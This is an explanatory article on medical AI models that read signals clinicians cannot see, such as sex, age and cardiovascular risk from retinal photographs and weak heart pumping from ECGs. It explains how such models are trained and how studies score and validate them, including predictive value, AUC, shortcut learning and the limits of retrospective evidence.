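# AI that detects medical signals no clinician can see or check

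## What these systems detect and what it means to check them

Some artificial intelligence (AI) models can infer things about a patient from an ordinary medical image or tracing that a doctor cannot see in it. They estimate sex, age and the risk of a heart attack from a photograph of the back of the eye, and they predict race from a chest X-ray. They also detect weak pumping of the heart from an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity that usually lasts ten seconds. The models are neural networks, programs that learn from example data by adjusting a very large set of numbers. Google researchers published the work on eye photographs in 2018, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has since cleared ECG models of this kind for sale. Doctors usually check a machine's reading by looking at the image themselves, but they cannot check these models' readings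 that way.

Advisory Board's *A routine ED visit, a life-saving AI catch* (2026) describes the case of Louie Quiros, a 45-year-old caregiver and security guard who went to a New York emergency department in February 2025 after four days of difficult breathing. His chest X-ray showed nothing wrong, and his ECG was abnormal but gave no clear diagnosis. After learning that he had recently breathed wildfire smoke, the doctors treated him for asthma and sent him home. The hospital was taking part in a trial of a model called EchoNext, which rated the same ECG as high risk. Staff called Quiros back a week later for an echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan of the heart. Each beat was pushing out about 10% of the blood in his heart's main pumping chamber, a measure called the ejection fraction; a healthy heart pushes out well over half. He had a heart transplant six months after the diagnosis, according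 to NewYork-Presbyterian's *AI Model EchoNext Receives FDA Clearance*. The hospital is an investor in the company that sells the model.

A cardiologist might have caught this case without the model. Roxana Mehran, president of the American College of Cardiology, said that a cardiologist would have ordered an echocardiogram on the strength of that tracing. The severity would have been harder to recognize. Pierre Elias, who led the development of EchoNext, told the same reporter that it would be "shocking" to diagnose terrible heart failure in such a patient from the ECG, and that a hospital could not afford to scan everyone whose ECG is abnormal. Noseworthy (2024), in *Application of Artificial Intelligence to the ECG*, described a 35-year-old man who came in after his sister's sudden death. A Mayo Clinic model put the probability of weak pumping at 76%, and the echocardiogram showed an ejection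 fraction of 18%. Such cases show that a model's warning can be correct, but not how often, because a healthy person flagged by mistake seldom becomes a case report.

### What clinicians read in each kind of data

A fundus photograph is a colour picture of the retina, its blood vessels and the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. Eye doctors check it for bleeding and leakage caused by diabetes, damage to the nerve, and vessel changes caused by severe high blood pressure. Peng (2018) explained in *Assessing Cardiovascular Risk Factors with Computer Vision* that to judge someone's risk of a heart attack, doctors instead ask about age and smoking, measure blood pressure and draw blood to test cholesterol.

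On a chest X-ray, radiologists look for pneumonia, fluid, a collapsed lung, an enlarged heart or a broken rib, but they don't try to identify the patient's race.

Clinicians diagnose some conditions from named shapes on the ECG. Attia, Harmon and colleagues give the standard examples in *Application of Artificial Intelligence to the Electrocardiogram*: a raised ST segment (the stretch just after the main spike) for a heart attack, and altered T waves (the bump that follows) for a potassium disturbance. A change has to be large to alter a named shape enough for a diagnosis. Ejection fraction has no named shape, but *Physicians and Machine-Learning Algorithm Performance in Predicting Left-Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction* reported that physicians have some success predicting weak pumping from the tracing.

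There is a physical reason to expect an ECG to contain more information than clinicians have terms for. An ECG sums, at the skin, the electrical activity of millions of heart cells, and a disease that disturbs those cells can shift many parts of the curve slightly and together. A reader who checks one feature at a time will miss such a pattern. However, Siontis, Noseworthy and colleagues (2021) state in *Artificial intelligence-enhanced electrocardiography in cardiovascular disease management* that some conditions leave no trace in the ECG, so no model can detect them from it.

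### How a network learns a feature that nobody has named

A computer stores an ECG as a list of voltages. A machine that samples twelve leads (electrical views of the heart) 500 times a second for ten seconds produces 12 × 5,000 = 60,000 numbers, which are the network's entire input. Photographs and X-rays are likewise stored as lists of pixel values.

The right answer, or label, comes from outside the tracing. For weak pumping, researchers search hospital records for patients who had an ECG and an echocardiogram close together, and label the ECG with the ejection fraction from the scan. A Mayo Clinic team did this for 44,959 patients and defined disease as an ejection fraction of 35% or less. EchoNext's developers used more than 700,000 such pairs. For sex, the label is an entry in the patient's record, and for cardiovascular risk, it is whether the patient later had a heart attack or stroke.

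Training then runs as a loop. The network multiplies and adds its inputs, layer after layer, using adjustable numbers called weights, and arrives at a score *s*. It converts the score into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

A formula called the loss measures how far *p* lies from the label *y*, which is 1 for disease and 0 for none. A common choice is

L = −[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

The program calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the loss, then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

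Suppose the last step of the network has a single weight of −0.7 and an incoming value of 2. The score is then −1.4 and the probability p is 0.20. If the echocardiogram showed weak pumping, so that y = 1, the loss is 1.62. Its slope with respect to the weight is (p − y) × 2, or about −1.60. With a step size of 0.1, the weight rises to −0.54, the probability rises to 0.25, and the loss falls to 1.37. Real training repeats this for all the weights over many thousands of patients.

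No one ever indicates where in the tracing the answer lies. Older computer programs could use only the measurements an engineer chose, such as the length of an interval or the height of a wave. In the networks that researchers apply to ECGs and images, the early layers consist of small filters that start with random weights, and training adjusts them along with the rest of the network. The resulting features may match something in a textbook or nothing that has a name.

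The source of a model's training labels determines how far it can surpass its users in reading the same data. Some ECG networks learn heart rhythms from the agreed readings of a committee of cardiologists, and a cardiologist can look at any of their outputs and dispute it. A network trained on labels based on ultrasound measurements has learned from information that someone reading the ECG doesn't have.

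The same freedom creates a hazard, because training uses any pattern in the data that lowers the error. Suppose a hospital recorded all its sickest patients' ECGs on one ward, with a machine that added a faint electrical hum. The hum would predict weak pumping, and the network's weights would come to depend on it. Researchers call a feature like this a shortcut, meaning that it predicts the label in the data at hand but has no stable link to the patient's body or disease. People can't rule out a shortcut by inspection if they don't know which features a network uses.

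Heat maps, which mark the regions of an input that most influenced the output, give partial help. Peng reported that the blood vessels stood out when the Google model predicted blood pressure, which makes biological sense. But a heat map doesn't show what about a region mattered, and Attia, Harmon and colleagues point out that it explains one example at a time without revealing the general rule. They also warn that a trained network returns a result for any input, even a kind of tracing that was not in its training data, unless someone builds in a quality check.

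### How researchers score the output

To score a model, researchers compare its outputs with a reference standard, an independent source of truth such as the echocardiogram. Noseworthy gives counts for 1,606 patients who came to an emergency department short of breath:

| | Weak pumping | No weak pumping |
|---|---|---|
| Model positive | 121 | 183 |
| Model negative | 43 | 1,259 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the model flags, here 121 of 164, or 73.8%. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom the model does not flag, here 1,259 of 1,442, or 87.3%. A doctor with a positive result instead wants to know how likely it is that this patient has the condition. The positive predictive value measures this as the share of flagged people who have the condition, which in this group was 121 of 304, or 39.8%, so about three in five warnings were false.

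Positive predictive value depends heavily on how common the condition is:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Carter, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Multisite, External Validation of an AI-Enabled ECG Algorithm*, measured a sensitivity of 84.5% and a specificity of 83.6% in a group of patients, 7.9% of whom had a low ejection fraction. The positive predictive value was 30.5%. If the model had the same sensitivity and specificity in a group of 10,000 people, 1% of whom had the condition, it would find about 85 of the 100 who were ill and also flag 1,624 of the 9,900 who were not, so about one positive result in twenty would be correct. Accuracy, the share of all outputs that are correct, does not show this. Attia, Harmon and colleagues note that for a disease that affects one person in a hundred, a model that always answered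 "no" would be 99% accurate but miss every case.

All these figures depend on a threshold, the probability above which an output counts as positive. Lowering it catches more disease but raises more false alarms. The AUC (area under the curve) summarizes performance without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that a random patient with the condition gets a higher score than a random patient without it. Suppose two ill patients score 0.9 and 0.4, and three healthy ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The ill patient has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1.0 means perfect separation. The AUC is easy to mistake for the share of patients classified correctly. When Peng wrote that the Google model could tell a smoker's retina from a non-smoker's "71% of the time", the figure referred to pairs of one smoker and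 one non-smoker, not to individual photographs.

A model may do well on patients who resemble its training data and badly on others, so researchers also carry out external validation, testing it on patients from places that supplied none of that data. Carter and colleagues did this in four American health systems, with funding from the device's maker. Attia, Tseng and colleagues (2021) ran a harder test in *External validation of a deep learning electrocardiogram algorithm to detect ventricular dysfunction*, applying a Mayo Clinic model to 4,277 adults from the general population of two Russian cities. The AUC was 0.82, which is respectable but lower than in the original study. At the original study's threshold, however, sensitivity was only 26.9%. About 26 of these people (0.6%) had hearts that pumped weakly, and the model detected roughly seven of them. It still ranked people fairly well,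 but the original threshold was poorly suited to the new population.

### Perceiving a finding and verifying it

Clinicians can verify some of these models' findings without being able to perceive them. Perceiving a finding means recognising it in the image or tracing the model received, while verifying it means establishing whether it is true by any means, including another test, a record or later events. A radiologist who sees a fracture on an X-ray does both at once. Elias, who has read more than 10,000 ECGs, told Physics World that he cannot see in a tracing what the model picks up, but the echocardiogram established within minutes whether the model was right about Quiros's heart.

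Checking a model's output by looking at the ECG can even mislead a clinician. Siontis and colleagues describe a young woman with hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a thickening of the heart muscle, whose ECG was only modestly abnormal. The model's estimated probability of the disease was 72.6%. After surgeons removed part of the thickened muscle, her ECG looked far more abnormal, but the model's estimate fell to 2.5%. A cardiologist who judged the two outputs by how the tracings looked would have had reason to doubt both, even though both fitted what the surgeons knew.

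How and how soon anyone can verify a finding depends on what the model claims. Ejection fraction is the easiest to check, because a doctor can order an echocardiogram right away, but the result can still be ambiguous. Harmon, Witt and colleagues (2021), in *Diagnosis and treatment of new heart failure with reduced ejection fraction*, describe a 41-year-old man for whom the model estimated probabilities of low ejection fraction of about 98% from his ECGs. His ejection fraction was 41% on an echocardiogram and 34% on a magnetic resonance scan. With the 40% cut-off that Carter and colleagues used, the model would be wrong according to the echocardiogram but right according to the magnetic resonance scan. An apparent false positive may also be an early sign of disease. In the Mayo data, patients with a positive output and a normal scan were about four times as likely to develop weak pumping later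 as those with a negative output. Missed cases can go undiscovered because doctors mostly scan people whom they already suspect or whom the model has flagged, so a patient with a weak heart and a reassuring output may never be scanned.

A doctor can check a prediction of a patient's sex by consulting the record or asking the patient. The prediction has no obvious clinical use because the answer is already known. But since researchers can easily get a nearly error-free label for every image, they can show with little doubt that the data hold information clinicians do not read there. Predicted age can also be checked against the record, but it is trickier to interpret. If a model estimates that a 50-year-old man is 62, the estimate is wrong, yet some cardiologists interpret the gap as a sign that his heart has aged early, which cannot be confirmed or refuted from his date of birth.

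Cardiovascular risk scores are also predictions about the future. If a model gives a woman a 10% chance of a heart attack within five years, her outcome alone cannot show whether the figure was right. It can be tested only across a group, where about 100 of every 1,000 people who receive it should have a heart attack. A useful model must also separate people at high risk from people at low risk. If it sorted the same 1,000 people into 500 at 2% and 500 at 18%, it would still predict 100 heart attacks, but it would also tell doctors whom to treat, which a model that gave everybody the average risk could not do. Such checks take years and need many events, and Peng acknowledged that the Google data contained only a few hundred. Treatment can also distort the results, because if doctors prescribe drugs to the people with high scores and the drugs work, fewer of them fall ill and the scores look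 too high in retrospect.

Some findings take longer to check than a same-day test but don't require a wait of years. Atrial fibrillation is an irregular heart rhythm that comes and goes, and a Mayo Clinic neural network estimates from an ECG in normal rhythm whether the patient has it at other times. Its developers counted a patient as positive if another ECG within 31 days caught the arrhythmia. A doctor can check the model's output by having the patient wear a monitor for a month. An episode on the monitor confirms that the patient has atrial fibrillation, but a month without one doesn't rule it out.

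Race presents a different problem, because models may infer it even when they were built for other tasks. In this research, race usually means the category that patients report for themselves. It is a social classification whose categories differ between countries and change over time, and no scan or blood test measures it. When researchers train a network to predict race from an X-ray, they can score it against those reports, as they do with sex. A network built to detect pneumonia, however, shows the radiologist only a probability of pneumonia, and not the intermediate numbers used to compute it, which may carry information about the patient's race.

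Researchers can test for the hidden information by training a second, small model to predict reported race from those intermediate numbers. If that model succeeds, the information is present, but the pneumonia result may not depend on it. Researchers look for harm by comparing error rates between groups of patients, which requires many cases and a trustworthy reference standard for pneumonia. For a single patient, a doctor cannot order an equivalent of the echocardiogram. Another scan may show whether the pneumonia is real, but not whether race affected the score, and nobody can repeat the X-ray with only the patient's race changed.

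## Accuracy studies of eye photographs: sex, age and cardiovascular risk

Most later research on eye photographs builds on a Google study, *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors in Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning* (Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2018). The researchers trained neural networks on photographs from 284,335 patients and tested them on two other groups, of 12,026 and 999 patients. The AUC was 0.97 for telling men from women, 0.71 for identifying current smokers and 0.70 for predicting major cardiac events in the following five years. The networks' estimates were off by an average of 3.26 years for age and 11.23 mmHg for systolic blood pressure (the higher of the two figures in a reading).

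The photographs came from UK Biobank and EyePACS. UK Biobank is a research project that recruited volunteers aged 40 to 69, most of them white and fairly healthy. EyePACS is an American service that screens for diabetic eye disease, and most of its patients in the study were Hispanic. Both programmes supplied patients for training and testing, though no patient was used for both. The study therefore lacked external validation in the strict sense, even though its abstract calls the test sets independent.

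A mean error is informative only when compared with the error of a simple guess. The preprint *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning* (2017) compared the network's estimates with guessing the group's average for every patient. In UK Biobank, that guess missed people's ages by an average of 7.06 years, and the network more than halved the error. For systolic pressure, the network cut the error only from 14.57 to 11.35 mmHg (the preprint's table differs slightly from the published abstract). Its estimates stopped rising at about 150 mmHg, so it could not tell high pressure from very high pressure. For body mass index, the error fell only slightly, from 3.62 to 3.29.

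Newer networks have not predicted systolic pressure much more accurately. *The German National Cohort* (2026) reports mean errors of 10.8 to 11.4 mmHg for seven network designs trained on a different population. The photographs may limit accuracy, and so may the labels, since a person's blood pressure changes from one reading to the next.

### The cardiac-event result

Predicting heart attacks and strokes has the most obvious medical use of anything in the Google study, but it rests on the least data. Only UK Biobank had records of later events. Of its participants, 631 had one within five years of the photograph. The preprint's text puts 150 of these in the test group, while a note to its results table counts 105 among people with no earlier cardiac event. Poplin and colleagues compared the photograph with simple facts about the same patients:

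| Predictor | AUC (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| Sex | 0.57 (0.53–0.62) |
| Age | 0.66 (0.61–0.71) |
| Systolic blood pressure | 0.66 (0.61–0.71) |
| Photograph | 0.70 (0.65–0.74) |
| Age, sex, smoking, blood pressure and body mass index | 0.72 (0.68–0.76) |
| Those five factors plus photograph | 0.73 (0.69–0.77) |
| SCORE, a European risk calculator | 0.72 (0.67–0.76) |
| SCORE plus photograph | 0.72 (0.67–0.76) |

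The paper reports that the photograph did about as well as the calculator. But age alone scored within 0.04 of the photograph, and adding the photograph to the calculator did not change its score to two decimal places. The calculator also lacked one of its usual inputs, because UK Biobank had not yet released its cholesterol measurements.

A network that estimates age and sex well will produce a fairly accurate cardiovascular risk score even if it detects no other sign of risk. Heart attacks and strokes become more common with age, and in middle age men have more of them than women. A network trained to predict these events lowers its error by giving older-looking retinas higher scores, and the training does not require it to detect anything else.

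A rough calculation shows how far age and sex would carry such a network. Suppose that a measurement follows bell curves of equal width among people who do and do not go on to have an event. Then

AUC = Φ(d / √2)

where *d* is the distance between the two groups' averages in standard deviations and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The AUC of 0.66 for age corresponds to a *d* of 0.58, or just under five years in UK Biobank. The Google network's age estimates accounted for 74% of the variation in true age, which is a correlation of √0.74 = 0.86. Blurring age to that extent shrinks *d* to 0.58 × 0.86 = 0.50 and the AUC to 0.64. Adding sex, treated as independent of age, brings it to about 0.65. This is already the bottom of the confidence interval for the photograph, and a partial reading of blood pressure would close some of the remaining gap.

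The calculation does not prove that the Google network worked this way, but an experiment in Qatar found that other networks did something similar. Gerrits, Elen and colleagues (2020), in *Age and sex affect deep learning prediction of cardiometabolic risk factors*, trained networks on 12,000 photographs of 3,000 people. One network predicted blood testosterone with an R² of 0.54, so its predictions accounted for 54% of the variation between people. R² fell to 0.03 when the team trained the network on women only, and to 0.04 on men only. Training on a random half of the whole group gave 0.48, so the smaller sample was not the reason for the drop. The network had been recognising each person's sex, which predicts testosterone because men have much more of it than women.

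Predictions of blood pressure kept more of their accuracy in the same experiment. The R² for systolic pressure was 0.44 among women and 0.19 among men, compared with 0.29 for the random half. The network trained on everyone also did better than a simple formula based on age and sex. Gerrits and colleagues concluded that the retina holds some information about blood pressure itself. They could not train separate networks by age in the same way, because age does not divide people into two large groups.

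A photograph might also stand in for a missing blood test, rather than add to a full set of measurements. Poplin and colleagues cited an American registry of heart patients in which fewer than 30% had all the data needed for a ten-year risk score, mostly because no one had measured their cholesterol. But networks are best at predicting age and sex, which every clinic already has on file, and worst at predicting the traits that require a blood test. In Qatar, R² for cholesterol and the other blood fats was 0.05 or less, although many participants took drugs that lower them. Peng, who helped to lead the Google work, said in Healio's *CV risk factors visible in retinal images* (2018) that the team hoped photographs could add information about cardiovascular risk but that "a lot of scientific work remains".

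### Sex prediction in other hospitals

Sex is a good test of how well such networks work on photographs from new sources, because it is recorded for almost everyone. In *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021) had doctors without programming skills build a network with a commercial Google tool. They trained it on UK Biobank photographs. It reached an AUC of 0.93 and an accuracy of 86.5% on later UK Biobank participants, but its accuracy fell to 78.6% on 252 photographs from Moorfields Eye Hospital in London.

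Nearly all of the fall in accuracy came from patients with disease at the fovea, the small pit at the centre of the retina that gives the sharpest vision. The network was right for 123 of 144 people with a healthy fovea (85.4%), close to its UK Biobank figure, but for only 75 of 108 with a diseased one (69.4%). The Moorfields patients were older on average, but age had no measurable effect on the network's accuracy. With only 108 people in the diseased group, the 69.4% figure is uncertain by about nine percentage points either way, but the difference between the groups is too large to put down to chance.

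Munk, Kurmann and colleagues (2021), in *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography*, included every standard photograph they could find at the eye clinic of Bern University Hospital, regardless of image quality or eye disease, for a total of 135,667 images from about 16,000 patients. Their network predicted sex with an AUC of 0.80. The lower figure reflects a harder task rather than unfamiliar data, because this network, unlike the one tested at Moorfields, was trained and tested on the same kind of patients. The team also sorted 260 of the network's predictions by hand. The network was right 145 times and wrong 61 times when the optic disc and the macula (the central area around the fovea) were visible, but no better than chance when they were not, with 25 right and 29 wrong.

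The Bern network's mean error for age was 6.3 years, almost twice Google's, but its patients had a much wider age range, from children to the very old. Their ages had a standard deviation of about 21 years, against 8 in UK Biobank, so guessing the average age for every Bern patient would have given a mean error of roughly 17 years. Compared with guessing the average, the Bern network reduced the error by a larger share than Google's did in UK Biobank. Papers often compare mean errors directly between populations with different age ranges, which is misleading.

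*Gender Prediction for a Multiethnic Population via Deep Learning* (Betzler, Yang and colleagues, 2021) used 172,170 photographs of 9,956 adults in Singapore and took each person's sex from the national identity card. The AUC was 0.94 when all of a person's photographs were combined and 0.87 for single images. The 0.87 is the fairer comparison with the Bern figure, which is also for single images. Per person, the AUC was 0.96 in the younger group and 0.90 in the older one. On images centred on the optic disc, it was 0.91 for Malay and Chinese participants and 0.88 for Indian participants, although all three groups had supplied similar amounts of training data. It dropped to 0.69 on 649 images that did not show the optic disc. Betzler and colleagues tested the network only on people from the same survey, though they expected their results to carry over to other ethnic groups.

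The review *Application of Deep Learning to Retinal-Image-Based Oculomics for Evaluation of Systemic Health* found that most sex-prediction studies used only internal tests and typically reported an AUC above 0.95. One study tested its network on four outside datasets and reported AUCs between 0.80 and 0.91.

Accuracy fell so much when the fovea was diseased or the optic disc was hidden that the signal probably lies in the anatomy of the eye. These changes should have made little difference if the networks had relied on a shortcut such as the make of camera or the black border of the image. Research with other instruments has also found anatomical differences between the sexes, with men tending to have a smaller fovea and a thicker retina. The drops in accuracy are a problem for clinical use, because the networks do worst on diseased eyes, which are common among people whose eyes are photographed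 in hospital.

Researchers could measure the loss of accuracy at Moorfields immediately by comparing 252 outputs with the corresponding records. If a five-year risk score lost as much accuracy at a new hospital, nobody there could find out for years.

### Retinal age

Since 2018 much of the research has moved from predicting age to interpreting the prediction errors. Researchers call the network's estimate the retinal age, and they subtract the person's true age from it to get the retinal age gap. They treat a positive gap as a possible sign of early ageing.

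The gap between predicted and actual age is made up of the same errors that developers try to reduce. A perfect age predictor would give everyone a gap of zero and would be useless as a measure of health, so a low mean error is not evidence that the gap is meaningful. The gap mixes real differences in ageing with the effects of blurred photographs, camera settings and the network's own mistakes. Only a link with illness or death can show that it reflects real differences in ageing.

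Part of the gap is also a statistical artefact. A network that minimizes its average error pulls uncertain estimates towards the middle of its training population. If its predictions account for 74% of the variation in age in a group with an average age of 57, its typical estimate is 57 + 0.74 × 12, or about 66, for a 69-year-old and about 48 for a 45-year-old. Without a correction, the retinas of healthy people seem too young in older people and too old in younger people. *Evaluating the reproducibility of a deep learning algorithm* reports this pattern in two small groups of healthy people, with mean errors of 4.95 and 5.64 years.

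In *Deep learning aging marker from retinal images*, Trofimova, Böttger and colleagues (2026) adapted RETFound, a large network that other researchers had already trained on retinal images, to predict age in 71,343 UK Biobank participants. The mean error was 2.85 years, and it rose modestly to 3.35 years in the Rotterdam Study, a Dutch population survey. The network's predictions for the Dutch participants also averaged nearly two years below their real ages. Trofimova and colleagues could not say whether the cause was the camera, the slightly older population or better health, so a predicted age two years below a Dutch patient's real age may not be a sign of good health.

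The other model came from Tohoku University in Japan. According to HealthDay (2026), Takahiro Ninomiya's team trained it on 50,595 photographs of adults without disease. Its mean error was 2.78 years on further images of disease-free adults, 3.39 years in an outside group of 135 eyes, and 8.63 years in another of 4,992 eyes. The Ophthalmologist described the larger dataset as more heterogeneous. Tohoku University (2026) said one of the outside sources was AlzEye, a research database from Moorfields. The 8.63-year error is larger than the 7.06-year error from guessing the same age for everyone in UK Biobank, although such a guess would also do worse in a hospital with a wider range of ages. In the group of 4,992 eyes, a doctor could learn very little about any one patient from a five-year gap between predicted and actual age.

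The Tohoku model gives a partial indication of when its age estimate may be wrong. It averages five networks trained on different parts of the data. When the five agreed more closely than usual, the mean error fell to 2.46 years internally and 2.87 years in the main outside group. A clinic could decline to report an age when the networks disagree. But networks trained on the same population can make the same mistake, so their agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy in a hospital if none of them was trained on data from it.

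Averaged over a group, age estimates from eye photographs rise as people get older. *Association between the retinal age gap and systemic diseases* describes 6,070 Japanese adults whose eyes were photographed at two visits about five years apart. Their average age rose by 4.9 years, and their average retinal age, the age estimated from the photographs, rose by 5.5.

Evidence also links the gap with illness. Trofimova and colleagues corrected for the pull towards the average and then followed people's health records. A larger gap was associated with higher rates of death, stroke, dementia, lung disease and cardiovascular disease, after they accounted for age and ordinary risk factors. The increases were small, between 3% and 20% for each standard deviation of the gap (a little under four years). One of the genes most strongly associated with the gap was *OCA2*, which affects eye pigmentation.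 This suggests that the colour of the retina also influences the estimate, although it has no obvious connection with ageing.

### Whether a retinal score adds to ordinary risk factors

For a doctor who already knows a patient's age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol, an eye photograph is useful only if it adds information beyond them. Syed, Trucco and colleagues (2025), in *Deep-learning prediction of cardiovascular outcomes from routine retinal images*, studied people with type 2 diabetes in Scotland, whose eyes are already photographed every year. The test group of 1,241 people had 288 major cardiovascular events within ten years, compared with at most 150 in Google's test group. Risk scores from the photographs and from the Pooled Cohort Equations, the standard American risk formula, both had an AUC of 0.697. The two scores had a correlation of 0.66, so they largely measured the same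 thing.

Among people with the same score on the formula, those with higher retinal scores still had more events, so the photograph added some information. The AUC rose to 0.728 when Syed and colleagues combined the formula, the photograph and a genetic risk score. It is unclear how much of that gain came from the photograph, because they added the genetic score at the same time.

A larger study, *Retinal photographs to predict life’s essential 8 for cardiovascular risk stratification* (Zhao, Yong and colleagues, 2026), shows how much a retinal score can reflect age. The team trained a network to predict a health score that the American Heart Association (AHA) calculates from diet, exercise, smoking, sleep, weight, cholesterol, blood sugar and blood pressure, but not age. They divided 25,750 UK Biobank participants into quarters by the network's output. People in the second-healthiest quarter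 died at half the rate of those in the least healthy one. After the team adjusted for age, sex, income, ethnicity, education and alcohol, the rate was 14% lower. After they also adjusted for the AHA score itself, it was 9% lower, a difference that chance could explain. The healthiest quarter still had a death rate 34% lower than the least healthy quarter after all the adjustments.

Each standard deviation of the retinal score was associated with a 10% lower rate of cardiovascular events after the same adjustments. With 2,428 events, this is unlikely to be due to chance. Zhao and colleagues concluded that the photograph significantly improved risk stratification. One of their measures, the continuous net reclassification index, counts any movement of a person's predicted risk in the right direction, however slight. AUC, which measures how well a model ranks patients by risk, is a stricter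 test. By the same bell-curve formula as before, an independent factor of this strength would raise an AUC of 0.72 by less than 0.002, so the effect could be real but too weak to change which patients a doctor would treat.

Trofimova and colleagues found a similar result for retinal age. Adding the retinal age gap to ordinary risk factors improved the ranking of people by risk of death, but the improvement for cardiovascular disease overall was so small that it could have been due to chance. They argued that once a model includes age and sex, even a useful new predictor hardly improves measures of ranking. This is a fair defence of the gap as a research tool, but it doesn't help a clinic decide whether to buy software that measures it.

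Reti-CVD, from the South Korean company Mediwhale, has the most evidence behind it of any product. Its direct forerunner learned from scans of calcium in the heart's arteries, a sign of atherosclerosis, rather than from heart attacks. *Clinical Positioning and Implementation of a Deep-Learning Retinal Biomarker (Reti-CVD)* (Rho, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reviews the studies. Adding Reti-CVD to QRISK3, the British risk calculator, modestly improved predictions in 48,260 UK Biobank participants, but the researchers had set the boundaries between low, moderate and high risk on the same people, which tends to make results look better than they are. In a Korean study of 1,106 people, the high-risk group had 3.56 times the rate of events after accounting for artery calcium and two other measurements of the arteries, but there were only 33 events. Most of the evidence comes from one research group,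 and the reviewers consider the product at best a supplementary test for people whose risk is borderline.

Together, these studies support the claim that photographs of the retina contain some information about future heart disease beyond age and sex. Researchers have not yet shown that this information is enough to matter to a patient whose ordinary risk factors are known. The case that it matters is stronger when nobody has measured those factors.

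### What stored photographs and records can establish

Nearly all of this research is retrospective, meaning that researchers tested their networks on existing photographs and health records. This design works well for showing that a signal exists. Separate teams have predicted sex in British, American, Qatari, Swiss and Singaporean patients, so the results are very unlikely to be due to chance.

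Accuracy studies are less suited to predicting performance in a clinic, partly because researchers choose which photographs to count. Korot and colleagues set aside about a third of the images in each of their test sets as too poor to grade. Their network was 77.0% accurate on the rejected UK Biobank images, compared with 86.5% on the rest. Zhao and colleagues began with 68,477 people and excluded 9,822 who had no usable photograph and 21,947 whose health data were incomplete. A clinic still has to deal with such patients, and people with eye disease are more likely to be among them because cataracts and similar conditions spoil the picture.

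The Tohoku team found larger age gaps in people who already had diabetes, heart disease or a past stroke. JST, Japan's science and technology agency, noted that these findings came from a single point in time, so they cannot show that a large gap comes before the illness. The team plans to follow more than 10,000 people for three years, according to Tohoku University's *AI can use photo of eye to estimate retinal age* (2026).

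Even a long follow-up would test only whether the prediction is correct. A doctor who sees a worrying retinal score might prescribe a statin the patient would have received anyway, or a drug that does the patient no good. Records from a time when no doctor saw the score can't show whether either would happen. To find out whether patients benefit, researchers have to give the score to some doctors and withhold it from others. Rho and colleagues found no such trial of Reti-CVD.

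## Accuracy studies of the electrocardiogram: weak heart pumping

Studies of weak pumping don't require the long wait for outcomes that studies of cardiovascular risk do. Most follow the design of *Screening for cardiac contractile dysfunction using an artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiogram* (Attia, Kapa and colleagues, 2019), which trained a neural network on paired ECGs and echocardiograms from 44,959 Mayo Clinic patients. In 52,870 other patients, the network detected an ejection fraction of 35% or less with an AUC of 0.93, a sensitivity of 86.3% and a specificity of 85.7%.

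Mayo Clinic (2019) described this test as external validation, but the patients came from the same hospital database as the training data. Paul Friedman, who led the study, compared the AUC of 0.93 with 0.85 for a mammogram. An AUC depends on how much the ill and healthy people tested differ, so AUCs for different diseases in different populations can't be ranked this way.

Tests elsewhere have mostly supported the Mayo result. Carter and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.92 in four other American health systems. The meta-analysis *Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence-Based Electrocardiography for the Detection of Heart Diseases* (2026) combined five external validations of various models, covering 101,875 patients, and found a sensitivity of 86% and a specificity of 79%. *Artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiography for assessment of left ventricular systolic dysfunction*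 (Bollmann, Pradler and colleagues, 2026) describes a direct comparison of four models on 1,203 patients, with AUCs from 0.83 to 0.93. The reference standard was magnetic resonance scans, which are more precise than ultrasound. The researchers who ran the comparison had identified 51 published models but could obtain only those four. For most of the others, the only available figures come from the developers.

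### Why a weak muscle might change the tracing

Each heartbeat starts with an electrical wave that spreads through the muscle and makes it contract. Damage that weakens the muscle can also disturb the wave. Scar tissue from a heart attack conducts poorly, for example, and the wave takes longer to cross an enlarged chamber. The Mayo team had hypothesized that the structural and metabolic changes in a failing heart would alter the ECG enough for a network to detect them. The network's accuracy fits that hypothesis, but it doesn't show which changes the network uses.

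Bollmann and colleagues report that heat maps and similar methods mostly highlight the main spike of the ECG and the T wave. In *An explainable artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiogram analysis model* (2023), Katsushika, Kodera and colleagues instead trained models on 178 measurements that an ECG machine calculates automatically, then extracted six criteria that a cardiologist would recognise. These included low voltage, a long QT interval (the time from the start of the main spike to the end of the T wave) and the abnormal Q waves that an old heart attack often leaves. Some of the signal therefore lies in features that already have names, even if doctors had not been combining them to estimate ejection fraction.

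In *Detection of Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction from Electrocardiographic Images* (2022), Sangha, Nargesi and colleagues trained a network on pictures of ECGs, because many clinics keep only a printout or scan. They used 385,601 ECGs from Yale New Haven Hospital and defined weak pumping as an ejection fraction below 40%. Although they shrank each picture to 300 by 300 pixels, the AUC on new Yale patients was 0.91. Shrinking the pictures that much removes much of the fine electrical detail, so the network must have been using fairly large features of the curves.

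Their heat maps, averaged over the 100 patients with the most confident positive outputs, centred on leads V2 and V3, whose electrodes sit on the front of the chest. The highlighted region followed those leads when the team rearranged the leads on the page, which is evidence against a shortcut tied to one part of the picture but weaker evidence about the heart. Bollmann and colleagues warn that such maps can look plausible even when the network is untrained, and they say any link between a learned feature and scarring is an inference that still needs testing.

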